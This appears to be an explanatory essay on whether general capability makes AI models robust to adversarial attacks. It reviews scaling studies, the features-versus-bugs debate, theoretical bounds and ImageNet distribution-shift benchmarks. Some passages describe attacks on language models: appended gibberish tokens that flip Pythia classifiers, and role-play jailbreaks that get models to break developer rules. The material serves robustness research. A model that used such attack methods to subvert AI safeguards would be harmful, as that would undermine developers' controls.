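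Gleave gave this argument only about 5% of the weight in his relative optimism, and 15 to 20% to the expectation that as the problems drew closer, more people would work on them. He was already worried that game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaStar failed in surprising ways.

### Concepts closer to human ones

Shah's main argument, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), is that he expects models trained on more varied inputs to use features that resemble the ones people use, such as objects, causes, three-dimensional space and what somebody wants. A model trained on a narrow range of inputs can use features that people ignore because, he says, they don't work well elsewhere. Grass, for instance, becomes a much less useful sign of a cow once developers add pictures of cows on beaches, in barns and in lorries to the training data.

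Gleave hoped for something similar from unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. He thought it might supply "a human ontology", meaning a set of concepts like ours.

Shah offered his argument, which he called an intuition, as a reason to expect that AI systems will become easier to interpret. It also extends to robustness. If a model sorts pictures by the same features people use, an attacker has to change those features to fool it, and people should notice the change.

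He also conceded that AI systems would eventually move beyond human features, though he expected them to learn those features first. A model that had gone beyond human features might label an odd picture differently from people because it had learned more than they had. Under the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, the different label would still count as the model's error.

If Shah's argument is right, breadth of training should matter more than size. A huge model trained only on images of pastures should stay fragile, while a broadly trained one should resist several kinds of attack it was not trained against. Successful attacks should also become visible to people, as Gaziv and colleagues found for adversarially trained networks. Researchers could test this on a very capable model without adversarial training. If the changes that fool it are still meaningless to people,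 its concepts are less human-like than Shah expected.

### Plain incompetence

Many failures under attack look like ordinary mistakes. FAR.AI's example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person but struggles with positions that require careful counting. Perhaps it is less surprising that an attacker can exploit such a system than that it usually wins. On this view, adversarial examples show that current models have only "a facsimile of intelligence", and the problem will mostly disappear once systems are truly intelligent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls this view plausible at first sight but expresses deep uncertainty about it.

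This explanation predicts that attacks will mostly exploit the kinds of input a model already handles badly, and that the gap between clean and robust accuracy will close as the model reaches and passes human skill. KataGo is evidence against this explanation, because it plays Go far better than people do but still loses to simple tricks found by FAR.AI's researchers.

Defenders can reply that KataGo is capable at only one thing, and that a more general system would have detected what was happening. This is consistent with the sufficiency claim, which is about general capability. But defenders who make this reply have to give up the simpler idea that a system becomes robust at a task by becoming very good at it.

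### More data and computing power

Gleave (2024) points out in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that some problems resisted more than a decade of research and were then solved with little more than extra data and computing power. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen is arguably an example. Robustness might be solved the same way, even if nobody can explain in advance how.

This argument relies on the general trend that models improve with scale, which has exceptions. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, note that larger language models gave wrong answers more often than smaller ones to questions about common misconceptions. The trend is therefore a reason to measure how robustness changes with scale, but it does not show that robustness improves.

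FAR.AI proposes plotting robustness and capability against scale and comparing how fast each improves. The gap between them will widen if robustness improves more slowly and should eventually close if it improves faster. If both improve at the same rate, attackers and defenders stay about where they are.

Whether robustness appears to keep up with general capability can depend on the measure. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power halves a model's error rate on ordinary inputs, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and cuts an attack's success rate by a tenth, from 80% to 72% to about 65%. The ratio of the attack success rate to the ordinary error rate rises from 8 to about 26, so robustness seems to be falling behind. However, the difference between the two rates shrinks from 70 to about 62 percentage points. A prediction that the gap will close is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies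 whether the gap is a ratio or a difference.

Attackers get more computing power over time, so testing every model against the same attack makes newer models look more robust than they are. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024) instead examines whether the computing power needed to attack more capable models grows faster than the power needed to train them. If scale is going to solve robustness, the power needed for attacks should grow faster.

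### Repairs by companies and by AI systems

Companies may make their models robust because fragile products lose them money. FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that few people were yet losing large sums to attacks on AI. FAR.AI expects spending on robustness to rise enormously, perhaps to the level of all current spending on information security, once a large part of the world economy depends on AI.

In the same podcast where he predicted robust classifiers, Shlegeris gave a reason for doubt, which is that a company can leave a flaw alone for years because something else is always more urgent. His example was Uber's driver ratings. He gives nearly every driver five stars, even though some are clearly more pleasant than others, and Uber doesn't seem to try very hard to get better information. He admitted that an Uber executive might have good reasons for this. He was talking about AI systems' goals, but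 the same could easily happen with a weakness that attackers rarely use.

If robustness depends mainly on incentives, it should track the cost of failure more closely than model size. Of two equally capable models, the one whose mistakes cost its developer more should be harder to fool. Robustness should improve after expensive incidents, and flaws that customers don't notice should persist. If robustness improved steadily with capability in research models that nobody sells, that would need some other explanation.

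Capable AI systems might also find and repair weaknesses themselves. FAR.AI expects robustness research to become cheaper as AI automates parts of it, but attackers will have the same help. Defenders would gain more than attackers if there is a defence that is hard to find but nearly impossible to break once found.

Cryptography gives some grounds for hope that AI systems can become robust. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, was still secure in practice when FAR.AI wrote. But the comparison makes AI's prospects look better than they are, because nobody can define exactly which pictures show a cow, while cryptographers can state exactly what a cipher must prevent.

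On this view, robustness should lag behind capability and then catch up, perhaps quickly, once AI systems do much of the research. This prediction is hard to test early because it implies that today's models will be fragile. A better test is whether AI help increases the effort needed for a successful attack faster than the effort needed for defence.

Incentives and automated research could both lead to robust AI, but only if people or AI systems work on robustness. They give us reason to expect robustness at around the same time as general capability, or somewhat later, but no reason to believe that general capability is sufficient for it. In 2023, FAR.AI guessed that a solution was more likely to come after AI had transformed the world than before.

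### Gleave's later tests

Gleave later tested this view at FAR.AI with Howe and others. They wanted to find out which robustness problems would disappear "by default" with larger models and which would need new methods.

Howe and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with similar designs and the same training data but very different sizes. They trained each model to do simple tasks, such as telling spam from other email. They then tried to make the models answer wrongly by adding ten tokens, or short pieces of text, to the end of a message. A spam email with gibberish at the end is still spam, so the correct answer stayed the same.

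In one study, larger models were only slightly and unevenly harder to fool until the researchers trained them against attacks. After that training, size helped much more clearly. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025), a later study that covered more model families, again found that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

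These experiments count against the idea that size alone will solve the problem and, somewhat, against incompetence as a full explanation, because the models performed very well when they weren't under attack. They are a weaker test of Shah's argument. The Pythia models all learned from the same data, so the breadth of training did not vary among them. The largest has only 12 billion parameters, which is small, and spam filtering gives little evidence of whether a model understands the world. The results have no bearing on incentives or on AI systems that repair themselves.

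By 2024, Gleave was asking whether the first models capable of large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. He thought the answer might depend on the attack. With enough adversarial training, a model with the right internal representation should be able to ignore gibberish at the end of a message. But jailbreaks that work more like social engineering, such as by getting the model to play a character, might become more effective as models become more capable, because such models learn more spurious correlations from their data. Shah expected nearly the opposite, since in his account broader training makes spurious correlations less useful.

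### Why the necessity claim is not enough

General understanding could be necessary for robustness without being sufficient. The argument that it is necessary shows, at most, that a model without broad knowledge will go wrong on some input, not that a model with such knowledge will be robust. A model could be able to explain that a painting of a bird is not a bird, yet still label a bicycle with birds painted on its frame "bird", because the computation that produces the label responds to feathers and doesn't use that knowledge.

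People are also a partial counterexample to the claim that general capability is enough for robustness. FAR.AI points out that members of cults have given up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives, although humans evolved among others who try to manipulate them. Being manipulated is a different failure from mistaking a cow for a lorry, but these cases show that general intelligence does not guarantee resistance to a determined manipulator.

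The best way to close the gap is probably to extend Shah's argument. Defenders of the necessity claim already accept that narrow models fail because they rely on shortcuts. Broad training exposes a model to many situations where those shortcuts give the wrong answer, so the model has to replace them with features that work everywhere. The same process would then produce both understanding and robustness. This explanation is much better than just assuming that intelligent systems don't make silly mistakes.

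The weak point of this view is that ordinary training discourages a shortcut only as much as the shortcut raises the average loss. Training therefore tends to keep a cue that works on nearly every picture in a large, varied collection, but an attacker needs only the pictures on which it fails. Shah himself said in the Future of Life Institute podcast that he believed a disputed finding that image classifiers rely on patterns people can't see but which help to classify new pictures. If those patterns accompany cows on beaches as reliably as cows in pastures, adding beaches to the training data won't stop classifiers from relying on them.

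*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment that shows how much average and worst-case performance can differ. A network had to tell whether a point in a high-dimensional space lay on an inner sphere of radius 1 or an outer sphere of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million samples. Yet most axes of its decision boundary had the wrong length, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres.

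A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. The network's boundary was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Write $a_i$ for the distance from its centre to its surface along axis $i$, and $x_i$ for a point's coordinate on that axis. The network answers "inner" if

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i^2}{a_i^2} < 1$$

The network classifies every point correctly only if every $a_i$ lies between 1 and 1.3. Suppose half of them are 0.9 and half are 1.5, so that all of them fall outside this range. With many dimensions, a random point's squared length is spread almost evenly over the axes, so the errors cancel out. The sum is about 0.84 for points on the inner sphere and 1.42 for points on the outer one, so the network classifies practically all of them correctly. But an attacker can choose a point on the inner sphere that lies along an axis where $a_i$ is 0.9. The sum for that point is 1.23, so the network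 classifies it as outer.

This example can also support the sufficiency claim. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that a person would realise long before seeing a million points that every distance from the centre is either 1 or 1.3. A model that had learned and applied this rule would have no wrong axes for an attacker to find. The network may therefore have been fragile because it was accurate without understanding the task.

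That reply is reasonable, but it makes the sufficiency claim depend on a kind of understanding that high average accuracy doesn't guarantee. Developers mostly judge general capability by average scores on many tasks. The claim holds only if training that raises those scores also teaches models the underlying rules, and if the models apply those rules even to inputs an attacker has chosen.

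## The view that robustness is a separate problem

Other researchers think that robustness has little to do with general knowledge. In their view, networks are easy to fool because of what ordinary training rewards, and because small changes add up when an input consists of many thousands of numbers. If so, a model could be robust without knowing anything beyond its one task, and knowing all about cows, boats and jumpers wouldn't necessarily make it harder to fool.

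Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results, and answers "cow" if the total is high enough. Shifting every value two steps up or down at random typically moves the total by about 776, because most of the shifts cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can make every shift push the total the same way, which moves it by 301,056, or 388 times as far. One common explanation of adversarial examples is that real networks, though not simple sums, behave much like them when the input changes only slightly.

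*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves a more general result. If images come from a generator fed with random numbers, then any two classifiers that almost never err share small changes that fool both. But people classify photographs accurately, and small changes to the photographs barely affect their accuracy. So either the assumption about the generator fails for real photographs, or the changes the proof guarantees are too large to count as small.

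### Useful features that break easily

The disputed finding that Shah said he believed comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. By a feature they mean any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. Let $y$ be +1 for a cow and −1 for anything else, and suppose that $f$ averages zero over all pictures. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

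$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A cow's outline passes both tests, because no two-step change can erase it. A faint texture that happens to be more common in photographs of cows may pass the first test but fail the second. Ordinary training does not favour the outline over an equally predictive texture.

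To test this account, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For one set, they recorded an adversarially trained network's internal response to a photograph, say of a dog. They then adjusted the pixels of a randomly chosen photograph until the network responded in the same way, and labelled the result "dog". The new picture has the features that the robust network uses. Its other features come from the random photograph, so they should not help predict the label. A new network given ordinary training on this set resisted attacks much better than usual. When the researchers built the set with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

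In their other experiment, they altered photographs slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified them, then labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so every picture in the set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels, where guessing would score 10%.

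In one version, they chose each wrong label at random. The fresh network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. Some of this accuracy may come from robust features, because the attack can add faint traces of them as well as fragile ones. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to such traces.

The other version largely rules out that explanation. It gave every image in a category the same wrong label, so all the dogs, for example, were labelled "cats". A network that learned what dogs look like would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The fresh network scored 43.7%, and 64.4% on a simplified version of ImageNet. It must have learned mostly from the faint alterations, and what it learned worked on unaltered photographs.

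A network fooled by a small change to an image may be using real information about photographs that people lack, perhaps because human eyes are not sharp enough, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests. Improving accuracy alone won't solve the problem, because a network that stops using a predictive texture usually loses some accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers will have to build "human priors" into training, meaning assumptions about which features a model should use.

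More recently, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reported such features in medical images, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) presented evidence that they can mislead ordinary networks even on unaltered photographs.

However, the features may be useful only for some kinds of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the features help little when a network learns without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of pictures. This gives some hope to people who expect broader training to solve the problem, since much of today's pretraining uses no labels. But most of the networks that Li and colleagues trained without labels on robust features were still easy to fool.

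### Some adversarial examples are bugs

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that an attack need not use predictive features. Nakkiran searched for changes that made one network give a chosen wrong answer while ten similar networks kept giving the right one. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time, but they produced the same error in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. A network trained on the altered pictures, labelled with the wrong answers, also learned nothing useful. It scored 2.5% on normal photographs, compared with 23.7% when the training pictures came from the standard attack.

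Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. Every picture is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a rule based on overall brightness can withstand a shift of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a shift of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. Missing world knowledge is an unlikely explanation for this failure, since the task requires very little and stopping training early gave the network no new knowledge.

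In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply by distinguishing two possible worlds. In the first, attacks exploit quirks of a particular network that have no connection with real images, and a network without bugs would be safe. In the second, attacks reverse features that help with classification. They say they never meant to claim that every adversarial example belongs to the second world. As long as some do, fixing bugs won't be enough. This answer is right, but it defends a weaker claim than the one in the original paper's title.

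Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They took attacks that fooled one network and scored each one by how far it shifted the answers of four others trained in the same way. A score near 0 means the other networks' answers hardly changed, which suggests a bug. A score of 1 means they changed as much as they would for a real change of category. When the attacker could shift each colour value by three steps, 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary network scored below 0.1. At eight steps only 0.2% did, so bugs matter mostly when the changes are very small.

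They also tried a training method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the network's parameters. It reduced the share of bug-like attacks at three steps from 39.6% to 16.2%. But manipulating the predictive features still took only about three steps, as it had before, while an adversarially trained network required about thirteen. This is good evidence for the reply to Nakkiran, because the method removed many bugs without making the features less fragile.

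Crawford and colleagues were less kind to the experiment with robust features. They repeated it and got these percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Attack of 3 steps | Attack of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary, on the set made with an ordinary network | 81.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary, on the set made with a robust network | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
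| Adversarial, on CIFAR-10 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |

The robust set helps against the weaker attack, but the benefit disappears at eight steps. The proposed explanation is that a network can learn fragile features from pictures that supposedly contain only robust ones. If so, cleaning the data is a poor substitute for changing how the network is trained.

### Too many features in too little space

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. This usually does little harm because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 other features each overlap with "cow" by 0.1 and the attacker activates each by 0.1, each one adds only 0.01 to the cow score, but together they add 0.5.

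In one experiment, small networks had to compress 100 features into 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison features interfered with one another about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one. For a larger image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Their indirect measurements suggest that it does, but do not show that superposition makes real classifiers fragile. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that superposition may be only one of several causes of fragility.

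If they are right, knowing more could even make a model less robust, because a network of fixed size has to overlap its representations more as it represents more things. A larger network could spread them out again.

### What robustness costs in theory

Between 2018 and 2021, theorists proved that robustness can require more data, lower accuracy or a much larger model. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) models two categories as round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions that overlap by a certain amount. A single labelled example is then enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by $\varepsilon$, reaching 99% takes a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. With far fewer, no method does much better than guessing. For the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, $\sqrt{d}$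 is about 55, and for the larger picture above it is 388. The theorem does not give the constants, so these figures show only how fast the requirement grows.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the data, and photographs do not form two round clouds. In another of their models, where every pixel is black or white, rounding each altered pixel to the nearer value removes the need for extra training data. They did find the expected kind of gap on CIFAR-10, though. An adversarially trained network fitted its training pictures even under attack, but got only 47% of attacked new pictures right.

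The theorem also assumes that a learner knows only what the examples reveal about where the clouds are. Knowledge from other tasks might therefore make up for missing examples. Broad knowledge would then be one way to make a model robust, but a large enough collection of cow pictures would also work.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the conflict between robustness and accuracy with one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the strong feature could be an outline that is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The weak features could be 10,000 textures, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for cows and −0.03 for everything else.

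1. One texture alone gives the right answer only 51.2% of the time.
2. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its expected value of 0.03 is three standard deviations above zero. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time.
3. An attacker now shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong answer. The textures in a cow picture average −0.03, exactly as if it showed no cow, and the classifier is right 0.1% of the time.
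4. The same shift moves the outline only from 1 to 0.94. A classifier that uses the outline alone is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can maximize both ordinary and robust accuracy. To exceed 95% ordinary accuracy, it has to follow the textures in some of the cases where the outline is wrong. But after the attack, a picture with a correct outline looks just like one of those cases from the other category, so the classifier gets it wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the ordinary error rate is $e$, robust accuracy is at most $19e$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%.

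These assumptions are doubtful for real photographs. Textures in a photograph are not independent of one another. More importantly, no robust feature in the model is right more than 95% of the time, whereas people label clear photographs of cows almost perfectly and still resist small changes. If the outline were right 99% of the time, the theorem would allow 99% accuracy both with and without the attack. A defender of the necessity claim can say that these better features come from general knowledge, but having them available doesn't make a network use them. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training still finds an accurate, fragile one.

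Experiments from the same period also supported this view. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce and lowered it when they were plentiful.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved the result about size. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. For $n$ training examples with $d$ numbers each, a model with $p$ parameters that fits the data closely has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

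$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels. With 60,000 parameters, the lower bound on the model's Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply its output can change with its input, is 28. The bound falls to 1 only at about 47 million parameters.

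The proof assumes that the labels contain some randomness and that the model fits them more closely than this randomness should allow. The bound doesn't apply if training stops before that point. The proof also assumes isoperimetry, which means roughly that any smoothly varying quantity has nearly the same value for almost all inputs, or that the data are a mixture of groups for which this holds. Nobody knows how well photographs fit this description. Bubeck and Sellke also expect the effective dimension of the data to be far smaller than the number of pixels, because real images vary in fewer ways. With that adjustment, they estimate that a robust ImageNet classifier needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robustly trained networks of the time had. They call this estimate highly speculative, and even if it is right, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model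 of that size will be robust.

Without isoperimetry, the case for huge models is much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concluded that a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough for data in general. The bound that holds for arbitrary data grows only as $n^{1/d}$. For MNIST, with $n = 60{,}000$ pictures and $d = 784$ pixels, this is about 1.01, which is practically no constraint.

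*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects these bounds to a different problem, in which a model can resist attacks on its training pictures but not on new ones. The paper proves that a smooth model which has memorised noisy labels must have this gap. Its general bound on smoothness again grows as $n^{1/d}$. For models with a small error, the bound also depends on how large a change the attacker may make. This makes the theory more precise but does not restore the demand for $nd$ parameters.

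### Who decides which changes matter

The best reply for defenders of the necessity claim is that somebody has to choose which changes adversarial training permits. An engineer who limits each colour shift to two steps already knows that such a shift never turns a cow into something else, so the network doesn't have to learn it. Ilyas and colleagues partly concede this point by calling for human priors.

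The reply matters because training a network against one kind of change doesn't always protect it against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, using 32 attacks of five types. One type warps a picture as if it were printed on rubber. Training against strong warping helped networks resist it but made them more vulnerable to all the other types.

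In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against small pixel changes and then tested them on six attacks they had not met, including artificial fog and snow. A score of 100 means doing as well as networks trained against the attack being tested. An ordinary network averaged 14.0. Training with changes of up to four steps in each colour value raised the average to 42.3, so some protection carried over. Raising the limit to 32 steps lowered the average to 31.8, even though the network resisted pixel changes better. The best network in the comparison, trained with a limit on the total change to a picture instead of the change to each colour value, averaged 50.7.

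Protecting a model against deliberate changes can also make it less robust to everyday ones. In one case, adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues accept that bounded changes are only a very small part of what models should withstand.

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that the choice of changes used in training matters, though training against one kind sometimes protects against others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) found that training against Gabor noise, a kind of striped pattern, also protected networks against pixel changes and warping, while training against distortions based on JPEG compression made them less robust to other changes. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) found that ordinary adversarial training works less well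 even when only the size of the change differs from training. A network that received the expected size as an extra input handled this mismatch better.

The problem extends beyond photographs. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared two attacks on software that detects malicious programs. One makes small changes to every pixel of an image that represents the program, and the other alters the program itself in a few places. Training against the program changes gave no protection against the pixel changes, and training against the pixel changes gave no consistent protection against the program changes.

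These failures show that somebody needs to know which changes matter, but that could be an engineer rather than the model. An engineer who knows that fog doesn't change which animal is in a picture can add fog to the training pictures. Much of this knowledge concerns light, lenses and weather, so engineers can reuse it for almost any task that involves pictures. It has little to do with general common sense, such as knowing what happens at football practice or why somebody might hang a bicycle from a tree.

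The reply is stronger when more kinds of change are permitted. An engineer who had to anticipate painted-on birds and every other such change separately would soon need something like Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia. A short list is enough only if training against a few well-chosen changes protects a model against most of the others. In tests by Kang and colleagues, training against a single kind of change gave about half of that protection.

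## Does broad training help when conditions change naturally?

Engineers can deliberately train a model to handle fog only if they anticipate fog. Natural shifts include changes that nobody anticipated, so they test whether broad training can protect a model where training on a list of known changes can't. They are also a milder test than an attack, because nobody is searching for the most damaging inputs. If broad training doesn't help with natural shifts, that is strong evidence against the sufficiency claim.

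Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers have built several other test sets with the same categories but different kinds of pictures, and they measure how far a network's score falls on each.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

A network that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on unfamiliar ones too. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network's score on shifted pictures with the score that its ordinary accuracy predicts. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of a network $f$ on the ordinary test, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ for the prediction. Effective robustness is the difference:

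$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

To find $\beta$, they plotted the two scores of 78 networks that had standard ImageNet training and fitted a straight line. The line is straight on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. For an ordinary accuracy of $x$, it has the form

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −0.6. For a network with 75% ordinary accuracy, the right-hand side is 1.10 − 0.6 = 0.50, which gives a predicted score of 62%. If the network gets 70% of the shifted pictures right, its effective robustness is 8 percentage points. For a network with 85% ordinary accuracy, the predicted score is 76%. If it scores 77%, its effective robustness is 1 percentage point.

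The network that scores 77% is still the better choice for labelling those shifted pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted pictures when researchers add a technique to a given network. The two measures can give opposite results. On neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard design, by an average of 8.5 points.

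Their tests included seven natural shifts, among them ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. Ordinary accuracy predicted the ImageNetV2 scores of standard networks almost perfectly. Techniques meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training and altering the training pictures, left scores close to that prediction. Effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what a network's ordinary accuracy predicts, also differed between artificial and natural shifts. Effective robustness to artificial noise, blur and weather had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

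As of 2020, training on more data was the main exception, but an inconsistent one. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, and one trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories reached 2.1. Two networks were trained on the same Google collection of 300 million images, hundreds of times more than usual. One reached 1.1, but the other scored −0.23, so it was no more robust than its accuracy predicted. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

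### A dragonfly labelled "banana"

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs chosen to fool image classifiers. They picked 200 ImageNet categories that nobody should confuse and downloaded user-labelled pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They discarded any picture that ResNet-50 networks labelled correctly, and any for which the networks gave the right category more than 15% confidence. Then they limited how often the same confusion could appear and selected clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they kept 80 of 81,413 downloads.

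DenseNet-121, a network of a different design, classified about 2% of these photographs correctly, some 90 percentage points below its usual score. Random guessing would get 0.5% right. A ResNet-50 labelled a dragonfly "banana", presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. It also labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face.

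These are good examples of the shortcuts that worry defenders of the necessity claim. Yellow is a useful sign of a banana, but it misleads when other yellow objects appear. However, a person can see the dragonfly without knowing what shovels are for. The network seems to lack knowledge of the shapes of dragonflies and bananas, which is part of the task.

The 2% figure comes from a set containing only pictures that a similar network had already got wrong, so it doesn't mean that classifiers fail on 98% of all dragonfly photographs. Taori and colleagues saw signs of this selection in the scores. Networks weaker than the one used to select the pictures scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least 8 points. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 improved much more slowly, even though its initial drop was far smaller.

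Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to raise the score of a ResNet-50, which started at 2.2%:

| Change | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1.7 |
| Pretraining on photographs of scenes | 1.6 |
| Best method of altering the training pictures | 7.3 |
| Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled pictures | 11.4 |
| Redesigned internal blocks | 14.6 |
| Redesigned internal blocks in a deeper network | 22.4 |

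The larger collection helped, and it was broader as well as bigger, covering about 21,000 categories. But a redesign that gave the network no new facts helped more, and pretraining on scenes, which also added variety, didn't help. These results don't suggest that missing knowledge was the main obstacle.

### Shops in France

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) compared methods across several kinds of natural shift. One new test, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. In another, a network has to sort Google Street View pictures of shopfronts into 20 types of business. The training pictures were all taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a newer camera system. The researchers then changed the camera, year or country, one at a time.

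An older camera or an earlier year made almost no difference, but in France the error rate roughly doubled. They tried several ways of altering the training pictures. AugMix combines simple edits, style transfer repaints photographs in the manner of artworks, and DeepAugment passes them through an image-processing network with scrambled internals. These are the percentages of wrong answers:

| Training | Photographs | Renditions | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
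|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

All three methods distort textures, which discourages a network from relying on them. This helps it recognize a painted or embroidered strawberry, which has the shape of a real one but not its texture. But French shops differ from American ones in architecture and design, and distorting the textures in a photo of an Ohio pharmacy doesn't show a network what one in Lyon looks like. No method helped with every shift, probably because each removed a particular weakness and the shifts exposed different ones.

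General knowledge seems useful for recognising the French shops, since a person who has never been to France can often recognise a bakery there from the bread in the window. But Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each version of the Street View pictures for only 30 days, so the only method they tested was training on altered pictures. They didn't find out whether broad pretraining would have helped, or whether training on a few thousand pictures of French shopfronts would have worked just as well.

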